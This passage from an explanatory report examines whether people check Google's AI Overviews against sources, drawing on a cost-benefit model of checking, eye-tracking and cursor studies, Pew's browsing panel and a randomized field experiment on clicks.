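Someone who doesn't check can expect to lose p × L on average. Someone who does check pays c, and still suffers the loss if the answer is wrong and the check misses it, which adds p × (1 − d) × L. Checking is the better choice when it costs less overall, which simplifies to:

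p × d × L > c

Suppose an answer has a 5% chance of being wrong (a figure chosen only for illustration), and a one-minute check would catch 80% of errors. If the question is when a nearby shop closes, a mistake might waste ten minutes. The check saves 0.05 × 0.8 × 10 = 0.4 minutes on average, which is less than the minute it takes. If the question is whether a passport is valid for a trip, a mistake might mean a missed flight and 1,000 lost minutes, or nearly 17 hours. The same check then saves 40 minutes on average. With these numbers, checking is worthwhile when a mistake would waste more than 25 minutes.

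Many of the clicks people used to make didn't involve comparing sources. For example, someone might open one page to find a shop's closing time and believe it. If they now believe the AI answer instead, they check sources no less than before, even though they click less. Whether they are worse off depends mainly on whether the AI answer is wrong more often than that page was.

The page layout can also change when it makes sense to check. If Google hides the citation cards or pushes the results further down, and a check takes two minutes instead of one, checking is worthwhile only if a mistake would waste more than 50 minutes. People might therefore check less when an AI answer is at the top because the layout makes checking more work, even if they have no position bias or automation bias.

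The calculation leaves out losses to other people. Someone who looks up a medicine dose for a parent spends their own time checking it, but the parent takes the risk. Someone who repeats a false claim to friends may never suffer for it. A person who considers only their own losses would check too little in such cases.

### How to tell a sensible choice from a bias

If people click less because they already have what they need, AI answers should make them more satisfied, since they get the same information with less effort. According to MediaPost, Google said in its reply to the Pew study that it had direct evidence of this.

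If people click less because they already have what they need, the lost clicks should also be the least useful ones. Searches with AI Overviews should then lead to fewer visits that end within seconds, and to longer visits on average. A field experiment by Agarwal and Sen found no significant difference in either, Search Engine Journal reported.

The most important prediction for source checking is that people should check more when a mistake would have worse consequences. The first two predictions could be true of people who never check anything. Researchers could test this one by giving everyone the same question and the same AI answer, and paying some of them much more for getting it right. If the extra money barely changed how often people checked, bias or habit would explain their behavior better than a sensible weighing of effort against risk. Comparing health questions with trivia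 wouldn't be a clean test, because the answers may also differ in how often they are wrong and how easy they are to check.

The behavior of students in Skitka's flight simulator is a reason to doubt this explanation. They thought the computer was wrong often enough that checking the gauges was worthwhile whenever the harm from a mistake was more than about six times the effort of a glance, yet they still followed most of the wrong instructions. But a simulated mistake did them no real harm, so they may have had little reason to check.

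### Judging the risk from the page

The main weakness in the case for not checking is that people have to estimate p, the chance that the answer is wrong, from a page that may give them few clues. They can usually tell how long a check will take and guess how serious a mistake would be. But a wrong AI answer can be as fluent as a right one, and a citation link shows only that Google has attached a source. People have to open the source to find out whether it supports the claim, which is the check they were deciding whether to make.

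A careful person can check too little if they underestimate the chance of an error. Someone who thinks an answer has a 1% chance of being wrong, when the real figure is 5%, will check only if a mistake would waste more than 125 minutes. The correct threshold is 25 minutes. If a mistake would waste between 25 and 125 minutes, they will skip a check they should have made, even though their reasoning is sound.

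Knowing the average error rate doesn't solve the problem either. If one answer in ten had a 40% chance of being wrong and the others had about a 1% chance, the average would still be 5%. If a mistake wastes ten minutes, someone who can't tell the answers apart should check none of them, but someone who could recognise the risky ones would check those. Over 100 searches, they would spend ten minutes on checks and save about 32.

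People may not learn much from experience, because they only learn from the mistakes they discover. They find out that an answer was wrong when they arrive at a closed shop, but they may never find out that an account of how a law works was false, and may trust the next answer a little more.

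## Whether people still look at the results below: eye-tracking and cursor studies

If people never look below an AI answer, they can't notice a snippet that contradicts it. Allawati and colleagues tracked the eyes of 36 people on pages with AI Overviews and found that they looked at the answer for nearly twice as long as at all ten organic results together. They still looked at the results for about 15 seconds per search. It's hard to say whether they would have looked longer without the AI answer, because every page in the study had one.

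### What an eye tracker records

When people look at a page, their eyes rest on one spot for a fraction of a second, called a fixation, and then jump to the next, a movement called a saccade. In Allawati and colleagues' study, the average fixation lasted 232 milliseconds. To find out what people are looking at, researchers draw boxes, known as areas of interest, around parts of the page and add up the fixations inside each one. Allawati and colleagues drew one box around the AI Overview and ten more around the organic results.

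Longer texts get more fixation time because there is more to read, so the researchers also divided the time in each box by its number of words. For example, someone who spends 20 seconds on a 100-word answer and 10 seconds on a 25-word snippet spends more total time on the answer but twice as long per word on the snippet (400 milliseconds versus 200).

An eye tracker can't show why someone looked at a snippet. They may be checking the AI answer or just reading down the page.

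### How people divided their attention

Allawati and colleagues ran their study at RMIT University in Melbourne. Most participants were under 29, all had a degree, and most used both search engines and language models often. Each participant did ten tasks. For each one, they read a short story that gave them a reason to search, such as wondering whether they gave less to charity than the average American, and then opened an imitation Google page for a ready-made query. They could open results and take as long as they liked, but they couldn't reword the search. The researchers left out health and politics to avoid upsetting anyone, so the findings may not apply to the questions where a mistake could do the most harm. The researchers saved the pages from Google in January 2025 and recorded the eye movements that November and December.

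On average, participants looked at the AI Overview for 27.3 seconds and the organic results for 14.8, although the results contained 2.8 times as many words. That is 170 milliseconds per word for the AI Overview and 34 for the results as a whole. The first result got 99.5 milliseconds per word, the second 70 and the seventh 36. (These are all higher than 34, probably because they leave out searches where a participant never looked at the result in question.)

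Adults typically read about four words a second, or 250 milliseconds per word. An average of 170 milliseconds per word on the AI answer is roughly what we would expect if people read two thirds of it and skipped the rest, or skimmed all of it. They spent 34 milliseconds per word on the search results, so they can't have read most of them.

Participants also spent little time looking at the lower part of the page, about eight seconds per search. They spent four times as long on the part visible without scrolling, which made up about 44% of each page.

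These averages probably hide large differences between people. Eleven of the 36 apparently didn't look at the tenth result in any of their ten searches. *Individual Differences In Gaze Patterns For Web Search*, an earlier eye-tracking study of ordinary results pages by Dumais, Buscher and Cutrell, found distinct groups of searchers, some far more thorough than others. An average of 15 seconds could come from everyone glancing at a few results, or from some people reading them properly while others ignored them, and those who ignored them would be the concern.

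The type of task also made some difference. Allawati and colleagues sorted the tasks into three types: finding a fact ("remember"), making sense of something ("understand") and breaking a topic into parts ("analyze").

| Task type | AI Overview | All organic results |
|---|---|---|
| Remember | 32.9 s | 13.5 s |
| Understand | 25.9 s | 18.5 s |
| Analyze | 26.0 s | 14.1 s |

People relied most on the AI Overview for facts, which fits Google's argument that it saves them an unnecessary visit to a website. When they needed to understand something, they divided their time more evenly between the AI Overview and the results, and the difference was no longer statistically significant. Oddly, they spent longest reading the AI Overview when they only needed a fact. The number of tasks of each type and the size of the AI Overviews varied, so the pattern may come from the particular questions and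 pages. The researchers call this analysis exploratory.

### Whether they were looking in order to check

At the end of the study, 33 participants wrote about whether they trusted the AI Overviews or the ordinary search results more. Fifteen chose the search results, 12 chose the AI, and six were neutral or gave mixed answers. But 15 found the AI more useful, and 12 found the search results more useful. People who trusted the AI mostly praised its convenience, which is not much of a reason to believe an answer.

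Eight people, a minority, mentioned a need to check. One said they had used the search results to "help confirm or cross-check" the AI Overview, and another trusted the AI more but double-checked anyway. The researchers didn't ask directly about checking, so others may have checked without mentioning it. They also didn't compare these answers with the eye-tracking data, so it isn't clear whether the eight looked at the results more than the others did.

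People may also look down the page because they still haven't found what they need. After each task, participants rated how relevant the results were, and they tended to have spent longer on the organic results when they gave a lower rating (a correlation of −0.33 across each person's tasks). If they were mainly checking the AI answer, that would not obviously explain the pattern, though poor results may also just take longer to judge.

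### Comparing the AI Overview with ordinary links

Allawati and colleagues used an older experiment to get some idea of how people would have looked at the page without an AI Overview. In *Providing Direct Answers in Search Results*, Wu, Sanderson and colleagues (2020) tracked the eyes of 30 people as they answered 20 questions using results saved from Google in October 2019. Some people saw only links, while others saw a short passage at the top of the page that answered the question, much like a featured snippet.

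When the page had only links, people spent 31% of their viewing time on the first result. They spent 20% on it when it appeared below a useful direct answer, and 9% when it appeared below an AI Overview. Allawati and colleagues suggest that an AI Overview in effect pushes the first result down to fourth or fifth place, since results in those places got 11% and 7% of viewing time on the page with only links.

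But people looked at the first result for about four seconds in every case, if we multiply its share by the total time. Its share fell because they spent much longer looking at the pages with answers.

| Page | Total time looking | Answer's share | First result's share | First result | All organic results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Links only (Wu and colleagues) | 12.5 s | none | 31% | 3.9 s | 12.5 s |
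| One useful direct answer (Wu and colleagues) | 19.2 s | 50% | 20% | 3.8 s | 9.7 s |
| AI Overview (Allawati and colleagues) | 45.7 s | 59% | 9% | 4.1 s | 14.8 s |

The time people spent on the first result was clearly different from the roughly 1.4 seconds they spent on the fourth result of the links-only page.

The length of the answer probably explains much of the difference in shares. The useful direct answers averaged 55 words, and people looked at them for 9.5 seconds, or about 174 milliseconds per word. The time per word was nearly identical for AI Overviews, which must have averaged around 160 words, so people don't seem to have read the AI answers any more closely than the older kind.

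The last column shows why comparing separate studies is risky. People who saw an AI Overview spent longer on the organic results than people who saw only organic results, but a difference in tasks is a likelier explanation than the AI Overview itself. Allawati and colleagues gave people a situation to think about, while Wu and colleagues gave them a short question such as "what are the largest cities in Australia?" The participants, pages and equipment also differed, and people in the later study had five more years of experience with answers on the results page.

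A control group would remove most of these problems. If researchers gave all participants the same tasks in the same month and removed the AI Overview for a random half, a difference in how long people looked at the results would most likely come from the AI Overview.

### What happened when researchers had a control group

Wu and colleagues assigned people at random, so the comparisons within their study are more reliable. Six people saw only links, 12 saw one direct answer above the links, and another 12 saw five answers, which they could click through one at a time.

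With one useful answer, people looked at the organic results for 9.7 seconds instead of 12.5, a drop of 22%, and looked at about five results instead of six. Almost all of the drop was in time spent on the second, third and fourth results. With five answers, the first of them useful, people read about four of the answers and spent 7.3 seconds on the organic results. More answer text seems to leave less attention for everything else, which is a reason to watch Google's recent move towards opening some AI Overviews in full.

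This supports the view that an answer at the top makes people look at the results less, but the drop is much smaller than the fall in shares suggests. The comparison also relies on a control group of only six people. They did 120 searches between them, but one or two unusually slow readers could have raised the group's average a good deal.

The researchers also varied the quality of the answer. For half of the questions, the group with one direct answer saw an on-topic but unhelpful passage. For a question about the difference between Medicare and Medicaid, for example, the passage warned about phone calls asking for financial details. People looked at these unhelpful answers for 6.5 seconds, three seconds less than at useful ones, and moved on to the results sooner. But they spent only one more second in total looking at the results. Since the same 12 people saw both kinds of answer, the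 size of the control group doesn't affect this comparison.

People who saw a useless answer also opened fewer pages than the control group, 1.8 per search instead of 2.4. Wu and colleagues suggest that people sometimes trusted the answer box too much, since 5% of searches with a useless answer ended without a click, compared with 1.7% of searches with no answer. This is very weak evidence, because those percentages represent only six searches and two searches. In some of the six, people may have found what they needed in the snippets. The useless answers were also fairly easy to recognise as useless, and a false AI answer can be much more convincing.

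There was also little sign that people compared the answer with the results. Someone doing that would often look back up at the answer after reading a snippet, but Wu and colleagues found that eye movements back up to an earlier item made up a smaller proportion of the total when the page had an answer.

People with a useful answer were slightly more satisfied (4.5 out of 5, compared with 4.3), but this difference wasn't statistically significant. Google's account predicts such an increase. But the researchers measured success by asking people whether they could answer the question, so someone who was confidently wrong would have counted as successful.

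### Whether people look because of the position

People don't look equally at everything placed at the top of a results page, which suggests that position alone doesn't explain the attention AI answers get. *The Good, the Bad, and the Random*, a 2010 eye-tracking study by Buscher, Dumais and Cutrell, varied whether the ads on a results page were relevant to the search. People paid more attention to relevant ads than to irrelevant ones. When relevance varied unpredictably from one search to the next, they paid little attention even to the relevant ads. According to Allawati and colleagues, the first organic result in that study drew the most attention, even though there were ads above it. Allawati and colleagues speculate that their own participants read the AI Overviews partly out of interest, and not just because of their position.

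Buscher and colleagues' result is evidence against the simplest version of the position account, in which people start at the top and read down. People evidently learn which parts of the page tend to be worth reading and skip the others. But position still matters. In *Text Advertising Blindness*, another eye-tracking study, people were more likely to overlook what they needed when it was in a text ad on the right than when the ad was at the top.

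The experiment by Wu and colleagues suggests that people may not learn to skip AI answers, even if the answers are unreliable. Half of the direct answers in the experiment were useless, in random order, much like the unpredictable ads, yet people looked at the answer every time. The researchers acknowledge that this may be partly because the format was new to people. The laboratory setting may also have played a part. Search Engine Land reported a lower figure from usability tests by the Nielsen Norman Group between 2017 and 2019, in which people looked at features such as featured snippets 74% of the time when they were on the page.

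False AI answers are also harder to learn from than irrelevant ads. People can see at a glance that an ad for garden furniture won't help them find a tax form, but they may never discover that an AI answer was false.

Position and interest probably both matter. People probably look at an AI answer first because it is at the top, and how useful it seems affects how long they keep reading. None of these studies tested the same AI answer in different positions on the page, so they can't show how much each factor contributes.

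### Whether people look at the sources inside the answer

People can check an AI answer without looking at the organic results by opening one of its citation links. The links caused problems for the eye-tracking setup, so Allawati and colleagues removed them and couldn't study this behavior. Their participants could check an answer on the page only by looking at the results below it. On a real page, they might have spent some of the 15 seconds they gave the organic results on the citation cards instead.

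The missing links may also have affected what people wrote about trust. One participant complained that the AI "did not cite its source", and three others raised the same concern. Google's real AI Overviews had links to sources, so these people were partly objecting to the researchers leaving them out. With the links included, the AI might have matched the search results or even done slightly better.

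In *Visual cues and trust in AI-generated search results*, Brüning Genannt Wolter, Haase and colleagues (2026) used eye-tracking to study Google's AI Overviews. The paper was on the programme of SEASON (2026), a September conference on search engines and society. Jiangen He and Jiqun Liu have studied how the presentation of sources affects attention and persuasion in conversational search, in a paper listed among CHIIR 2026's *Accepted Papers*.

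Clicks on citation links are easier to count than glances, but they are a poor guide to whether people saw the links. *AllSERP* (Edmonds, 2026) analysed eye-tracking data from 2,776 searches on real Google pages. People looked at 99.7% of the rows of ads at the top of the page, but only 10% of clicks landed on them. They looked at 44% of the "People also ask" boxes but clicked on them only twice in total. Someone might likewise notice that an AI answer cites a well-known hospital and trust the answer more without checking the source.

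### An industry study of scrolling

The search marketing consultants Kevin Indig and Eric van Buskirk looked at how people use real AI Overviews, including the citation links, in Growth Memo's *The first-ever UX Study of Google’s AI Overviews*. Two companies that sell search marketing services sponsored the study. In March and April 2025, Indig and van Buskirk had about 70 US adults do eight Google searches, six of which produced an AI Overview, on their own phones or computers. They recorded people's screens and asked them to think aloud, but didn't track their eyes.

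Few people clicked on a source. Of the 42 phone users, 19% clicked something related to a citation in the AI Overview, as did 7.4% of the 27 desktop users. Those percentages match eight people and two people, far too few to tell whether the device made a difference. Desktop AI Overviews also had hardly any links in their main text at the time, and people found the link icon confusing.

Growth Memo reports that half of the participants scrolled no more than 30% of the way down the AI Overview, but it also gives an average of 75%. These figures can't both be right, because if half of the participants stopped at 30% or earlier, the average could be no higher than 65%, even if everyone else scrolled to the bottom. The 75% is probably the mistake, since the averages for individual search types range from 34% to 54%. The 30% figure is also hard to interpret, because people can read whatever is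 already on the screen without scrolling.

Most people continued past the AI Overview, and in about four searches out of five they took their final answer from something else on the page, such as an organic result, a forum or a map. Some of the tasks, like finding a promo code for a car rental, more or less required this. Indig and van Buskirk also report that 18% of users opened another result "just to double-check" after reading an AI Overview or an ordinary result. Elsewhere they say that people sought reassurance in 38% of sessions with an AI Overview, for example by opening a second organic result. They don't explain how the two figures are related. Either would mean that a sizeable minority check something, but participants had to justify their choices out loud, which probably made them more careful than they would be alone.

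The study is only weak evidence that people check more when a mistake would be more serious, partly because scrolling through an answer isn't the same as checking it. Participants scrolled further through answers about health (52%) and money (46%) than through answers about promo codes (34%). But they scrolled furthest through the answer about waterproofing boots (54%), which suggests that they scrolled to follow instructions as often as to weigh risks.

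### What cursor movements add

Van Buskirk later used a much larger dataset for Search Engine Journal's *846,000 Google Searches Reveal How AI Overviews Are Changing User Behavior* (2026), another industry study. The data came from Surfer SEO, a company whose users tend to be interested in marketing, and covered US searches in February and March 2026. It included each person's cursor position, recorded once a second. People's eyes often follow the cursor when they are reading or deciding, but much less when they are distracted or idle.

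People stayed on the results page longer when it had an AI Overview. On informational searches, 45% were still active after 21 seconds, compared with 22% without one. When people were looking for a particular website, the shares were 46% with an AI Overview and 12% without.

This doesn't show that the AI Overview kept people on the results page, because Google decides which searches get one. Someone who types only a company's name is in more of a hurry than someone who adds a question about refunds. When an AI Overview appeared, between 42% and 49% of people were still active after 21 seconds in each of the study's five types of search. Van Buskirk takes this to mean that AI Overviews make different searchers behave alike. It could equally mean that Google shows AI Overviews mostly on searches that take some reading, whatever their type.

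On pages with an AI Overview, people left their cursor motionless for more of the time (44% compared with 29%), but also moved it over more of the visible screen (83% compared with 66%). Van Buskirk suggests that they were reading and evaluating the page more thoroughly. However, a cursor covers more of the screen when someone stays longer, and it may be motionless because they are reading closely or because they have stepped away. The AI answer may also fill the visible screen, so moving the cursor over 83% of the screen doesn't mean that people reached the results below.

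Scrolling gives the best hint of whether people compare what is on the page. With an AI Overview, 59% of people scrolled back up at some point, compared with 51% without one. Among those who did, upward movement typically made up 47.5% of all scrolling with an AI Overview and 27% without one. That means they scrolled back up about nine tenths of the distance they had scrolled down when there was an AI Overview, and a little over a third when there wasn't.

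Van Buskirk treats this as a sign that people were comparing results. They may have gone back to the AI answer to check whether it agreed with what they had just read, or because they had glanced at the results and decided not to read them. Wu and colleagues found proportionally fewer backward eye movements when there was an answer, but the answers in their study were short enough to leave about five results on the screen, so people could compare them without scrolling. A long AI Overview can push the results out of sight, so even a quick comparison requires scrolling down and back up.

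## Whether the answer and its position reduce visits to websites: field experiments and browsing panels

In March 2025, 900 US adults let the Pew Research Center log every web address they visited, including 68,879 different Google searches. According to *Google users are less likely to click on links* (Pew Research Center, 2025), they clicked an organic result on 8% of visits to pages with an AI Overview and 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked a source cited in the AI Overview on 1% of visits to pages that had one. They stopped browsing after 26% of visits to pages with an AI Overview, compared with 16% of visits to pages without one.

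Some journalists read these figures as cause and effect. Nolan (2025), in *Google's AI Overviews are cutting off the oxygen to the web*, presented them as evidence that AI Overviews were fundamentally changing how people use search results. But the Pew researchers, Chapekis and colleagues, say their data can't support causal claims.

Google decides which searches get an AI Overview, which is a problem here as it was with van Buskirk's cursor data. If AI Overviews appear mostly on searches that need only a short answer, people will click less on those pages even if nobody reads the AI Overview.

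### Comparing searches with similar wording

Chapekis and colleagues tried to allow for this with a regression on 91,121 visits to results pages. They estimated the chance of a click from whether the page had an AI Overview, whether the query began with a question word, whether it had both a noun and a verb, and how many words it had. They also allowed for some panelists being more likely to click than others.

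The regression model uses odds, the number of visits with a click divided by the number without. Click rates of 15% and 8% correspond to odds of 0.18 and 0.087, and the second is 0.49 times the first. The model's coefficient for an AI Overview is −0.68 on the log-odds scale, which multiplies the odds by e^−0.68, or about 0.51. Adjusting for wording and personal habits therefore hardly changed the result.

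But 0.51 applies only at the model's reference values: a query that isn't a question, doesn't contain both a noun and a verb and, taken literally, has no words at all. The model lets the size of the gap vary with the wording. For a three-word query without those features, the coefficients give an odds ratio of about 0.54. For a ten-word question with a noun and a verb, the sum is:

−0.6805 + 0.1226 + 0.1240 + (10 × 0.0194) ≈ −0.24, and e^−0.24 ≈ 0.79

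That gap is much smaller, and long questions are the searches most likely to get an AI Overview. The 0.79 is a rough figure because only the effect of length is clearly distinguishable from chance. Using length alone gives about 0.61 for ten words. With either figure, "half as likely to click" probably overstates the difference for people who type full questions.

The difference in sessions ending is also less clear for questions. At the reference values, the odds that a session ends are 1.6 times as high when the results page has an AI Overview, but only about 1.2 times as high for queries that begin with a question word. People who ask Google a question may often stop after reading the results page, whether or not it has an AI Overview.

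Personal habits mattered more than any of these factors. A panelist one standard deviation above the average had about five times the average panelist's odds of clicking a result.

The regression can't account for what people wanted from a search. "Capital of Peru" and "BBC weather London" are classified the same way because both have three words and no verb, even though only the second names a website.

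### Google's objection to the Pew study

Google said that the study relied on "a flawed methodology and skewed queryset", according to PPC Land, a trade publication that covers search advertising.

The complaint about the queries isn't very convincing, because the study included everything the panelists typed into Google for a month. The polling company Ipsos recruited the panel by sampling home addresses, to make it as representative of US adults as possible. People who agree to install tracking software may still differ from people who refuse, but nearly every study of this kind has that problem.

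The criticism of the method is stronger, because the researchers never saw the pages their panelists saw. They reran the searches in April 2025, on 7 to 17 April according to Pew Research Center, or on 10 and 11 April according to Chapekis and colleagues. That was between one and seven weeks after the original searches, and an AI Overview could have appeared or disappeared in the meantime.

If those errors were random, they would have made the gap look smaller than it was. For example, if one in five of the searches labelled as having an AI Overview didn't have one in March, and one in 20 of the others did, the published rates of 8% and 15% would reflect true rates of about 6% and 15.5%. But the errors may not have been random. If Google added AI Overviews in early April to searches where people seldom click, the study would link the AI Overviews to low click rates that existed before them.

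The researchers also missed clicks on links that had dropped off the page by April. This probably lowered the measured click rate most for news searches, where results change quickly and AI Overviews are rare. That would again make the gap look smaller.

When a page was both a cited source and an organic result, the researchers counted any click on it as a click on the source. The 1% figure may therefore include people who clicked the organic result and not the citation.

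Google's objection is a good reason to distrust the exact percentages, but not to doubt that there is a gap. A stronger objection is that people might have clicked less on the searches with AI Overviews even without the overviews. To test that, researchers need to remove AI Overviews for some people and keep them for others.

### Hiding the AI Overview at random

Saharsh Agarwal of the Indian School of Business and Ananya Sen of Carnegie Mellon University ran this experiment in January and February 2026. They had registered their plan in advance in *AI Summaries and Online Search Behavior* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026). They hoped for about 1,500 participants and got 1,065, but their pilot tests suggested that 125 people per group would be enough to detect a change of five percentage points in clicks.

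The researchers turned away some of the 3,710 people who started the screening survey, including those who used other browsers or rarely searched. They also excluded 19 people who worked for Google as search-quality raters, according to PPC Land.

The participants installed a Chrome extension on their desktop computers and used Google as usual for two weeks. For 396 of them, the extension only recorded what happened. For another 374, it removed each AI Overview as the page loaded and moved up everything below it. The remaining participants got AI Mode for every search. A computer assigned people to groups at random, so those who saw AI Overviews and those who didn't should have been alike in other respects.

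At the end of the study, over 95% of people in both groups said they had seen no change to Google or weren't sure. Radsch reports that, according to Sen, only one participant guessed the study was about AI Overviews. Participants are therefore unlikely to have clicked more because they thought the researchers wanted them to.

The extension recorded when Google supplied an AI Overview, even if it then hid the Overview, so Agarwal and Sen could compare the same kind of search in both groups. They published a draft in April 2026 and revised it in June.

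| Searches | Measure | AI Overview shown | AI Overview hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google supplied an AI Overview (April draft) | Outside clicks per search | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| | Zero-click searches | 72% | 54% |
| Google supplied an AI Overview (June revision) | Outside clicks per search | 0.37 | 0.62 |
| | Zero-click searches | 73% | 54% |
| Google supplied none (April draft) | Outside clicks per search | 0.63 | 0.66 |
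| | Zero-click searches | 50% | 47% |

AI Overviews reduced outside clicks by 39.8% and increased zero-click searches by 34.5%, according to the abstract of the revised version of Agarwal (2026), *The Impact of Google AI Overviews on Publisher Traffic and User Experience*. Clicks on ads didn't change measurably.

The 34.5% is a relative increase. Out of every 100 searches with an AI Overview, 73 ended without an outside click, and about 54 would have ended that way without the AI Overview. The AI Overview therefore accounted for about 19 of the 73, or roughly a quarter. Google is right that people often leave a results page without clicking for other reasons, but the AI Overview still reduced the number of searches that led to a website from 46 to 27 per 100.

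The last two rows of the table are a placebo comparison, which checks the experiment's design. They cover searches where Google supplied no AI Overview, so the extension had nothing to hide. Both groups saw the same kind of page and should have behaved alike. If people in the hidden group were already more inclined to click, or if the extension had changed the page in some other way, they would probably have clicked more on these searches too. They made 0.03 more clicks per search, a difference small enough to be chance.

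After the two weeks, about 60% of participants kept the extension, and the researchers swapped the groups, hiding AI Overviews from people who had been seeing them and restoring them for the others. In *Quantifying the impact of AI Overviews on outbound clicks*, Sen told Seufert that the results were consistent in both periods, with people clicking more when the AI Overview was hidden. An accidental difference between the groups is unlikely to explain that result.

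However, the experiment compares pages with AI Overviews to pages Google didn't design. Without AI Overviews, Google might have put a featured snippet at the top of some of these pages, and featured snippets also reduce clicks. The effect of replacing a featured snippet with an AI Overview could be smaller than 39.8%.

### What the experiment suggests about Pew's comparison

Agarwal and Sen's experiment also gives some idea of how misleading a comparison like Pew's is likely to be. Among only the people who saw Google as normal, there were 0.38 clicks per search with an AI Overview and 0.63 per search without one, a difference of 40%. The randomised comparison in the same draft gives a 38% reduction.

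The two figures are close because the two groups of searches were similar. When the AI Overview was hidden, people clicked 0.61 times per search on searches that would have had one, compared with 0.63 on searches where Google supplied none. The simple comparison is slightly less accurate for zero-click searches, giving a gap of 22 percentage points compared with 18 in the experiment.

By contrast, much of the gap that Gleason and colleagues found for older direct answers disappeared once they matched similar queries. AI Overviews appear on a much wider range of searches than those answers did.

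This makes it less likely that Pew's gap is only due to differences in what people searched for. It doesn't prove that AI Overviews caused the whole gap, because the people, the year and the page layout were different.

### Satisfaction, stated trust and number of searches

Agarwal and Sen found no sign that people with AI Overviews find searching easier, although they should if the overviews save them unnecessary visits. At the end of the experiment, the groups with and without AI Overviews both gave average ratings of about 4 out of 5 for their satisfaction with Google, the quality of the information and how easy it was to find.

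This is evidence against Google's account, but Agarwal told Seufert that people might have forgotten small gains in convenience by the time they answered the survey. Saving 20 seconds on a search is useful, but few people would remember it two weeks later. The survey could evidently detect larger changes, because people in the AI Mode group gave much lower ratings. AI Overviews probably made searching a little more convenient at best.

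The researchers also asked people how much they trusted AI-generated information online. At the start, trust averaged 3.37 out of 5 in the group that saw AI Overviews and 3.34 in the group that didn't. At the end, it was still a little above 3 in both groups, with no meaningful difference between them. Two weeks without AI Overviews apparently don't change how much people trust AI-generated information in general. The question wasn't specific to search, so the responses don't show whether people find an AI answer more believable when it appears at the top of the page.

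Trust may still have affected who clicked. Agarwal and Sen compared people who had rated their trust at 4 or 5 with everyone else. The trusting group made 0.10 fewer clicks per search when AI Overviews were visible, but the difference was only about 0.02 when the Overviews were hidden. People who trust AI may be more willing to accept its answer and stop there, which would explain this pattern, but the change from 0.10 to 0.02 could easily be due to chance.

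People who said they were comfortable using AI tools clicked 0.14 fewer times per search than others when AI Overviews were visible, and about as often as others when they were hidden. Hiding the AI Overview added about 0.32 clicks per search for people over the median age of 37 and about 0.18 for younger people. Both results are tentative, because the researchers tested five traits and these two passed only the least strict threshold for significance.

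AI Overviews also made no measurable difference to how often people searched. People who saw them did an average of 98 searches in two weeks, and people who didn't see them did about five fewer, with a margin of error from 22 fewer to 12 more. Google says that AI Overviews have increased usage by over 10% for the types of queries that show them. In this experiment, a 10% increase in those queries would have meant about four extra searches per person, too few for the researchers to detect, so Google's claim could still be true.

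### What kind of visits disappeared

For the June revision, Agarwal and Sen tested Reid's claim that AI Overviews mainly remove "bounced clicks". According to PPC Land, they measured how often people used the back button to return to Google, how often they left a site within ten seconds without doing anything else there, and how long they stayed. None of these differed meaningfully between the groups.

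AI Overviews seem to have removed long and short visits alike, including quick looks at a source to confirm a fact. If Reid were entirely right, every extra click in the group with AI Overviews hidden would have been a bounce. That group made 0.62 clicks per search, 0.25 more than the group that saw AI Overviews. If, for example, 20% of clicks were bounces when people saw AI Overviews, the share in the hidden group would have been about 52%, a difference that would have been hard to miss.

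### Whether the top position makes the difference

According to the April draft, Google put the AI Overview above everything else on the page in more than 80% of the searches that had one. In those searches, hiding the AI Overview raised clicks by 88%, from 0.32 to 0.60 per search. When Google had placed it lower down, hiding it had no measurable effect, with 0.68 clicks per search when it was visible and 0.69 when it was hidden.

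This seems to fit the position argument, and Agarwal and Sen write at one point that AI Overviews affect behavior only in the most prominent position. But they also warn that they didn't vary the position themselves. Google chose it and probably had reasons for placing some answers lower.

The searches themselves seem to have differed. Even with the AI Overview hidden, people clicked more often when it would have been lower on the page (0.69 compared with 0.60). They also clicked the first organic result more often (0.31 times per search compared with 0.23). More of them may have been looking for a particular website, in which case they might have ignored an AI Overview anywhere on the page.

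The June revision makes it more plausible that the apparent effect of position is really an effect of what people wanted. PPC Land reports that hiding the AI Overview added 0.26 clicks per search when people wanted information. When they wanted a particular site or wanted to buy something, the effect wasn't distinguishable from zero, although there were fewer of these searches and the estimates were less precise. If Google tends to put AI Overviews lower on searches for particular sites, this difference could look like an effect of position. Comparing high and low AI Overviews on informational searches alone would help test this, but only random placement would isolate the effect of position.

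Even when an AI Overview is at the top, hiding it removes the answer and also moves every link up the page. People may then click more because they no longer have an answer, or because they can see the first result without scrolling. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

Clicks on individual results don't separate the two explanations either. With the AI Overview at the top, clicks per search fell from 0.23 to 0.12 on the first organic result, from 0.09 to 0.04 on the second and from 0.05 to 0.02 on the third. The first result lost the most clicks, but all three lost roughly half of what they had. In the cascade model, this would happen whether the answer satisfied half of all searchers or a long block of text made half of them give up before reaching the links.

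To tell whether the answer or the space it takes up reduces visits, researchers could show another group a box of the same height with nothing useful in it. The useless answers in Wu and colleagues' experiment came close to this. People opened fewer web pages when they saw a useless answer than when they saw no answer, which suggests that the box itself prevents some visits. However, the comparison group was very small.

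### Why the two studies count so differently

In the Pew study, people clicked an organic result on 15% of visits to results pages without an AI Overview, whereas in the experiment, 46% of searches with the AI Overview hidden led to an outside click. Both studies were of US adults using Google, so this large difference needs explaining.

| | Chapekis and colleagues | Agarwal and Sen |
|---|---|---|
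| Unit | Visit to a results page | Search |
| How they identified a click | The next address matched a link on a copy of the page from April | The extension recorded the click |
| People | Panel recruited by home address | Paid volunteers who used desktop Chrome regularly |
| When | March 2025 | January–February 2026 |
| Clicked, no AI Overview | 15% | 46% |
| Clicked, AI Overview | 9% | 27% |

(The 9% adds Pew's 8% for organic results and 1% for cited sources, because Agarwal and Sen counted both.)

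Some of the difference arises because Pew counts visits to results pages, while Agarwal and Sen count searches. Pew's panelists made 91,121 visits to results pages for 68,879 different searches. If someone looks up bike locks, reloads the results page and then opens a review, Pew could record two visits, one of them with a click, for a rate of 50%. Agarwal and Sen would record one search with a click, for a rate of 100%.

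Pew Research Center's matching method probably explains more. Pew reports that about two thirds of searches ended with people either continuing on Google or going to a site that didn't match any link. Some of the people who went to another site had probably clicked a result that Pew couldn't identify.

The participants were different too. Agarwal and Sen accepted only people who had visited at least 25 different websites in the previous 20 days, among other requirements. People who browse that much on a desktop computer may well click more than the average adult. Google also changed its results page during the ten months between the studies. Nobody has measured how much each of these differences contributed.

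The proportional drop is still almost the same, at 40% in the Pew figures and 41% in the experiment. The close match is partly luck, because Pew rounded its percentages and the unrounded figures could give a drop anywhere from 31% to 48%. But most of the differences in method would raise or lower both click rates together, so the proportional drop is a better guide than the click rates from either study.

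### Another field experiment

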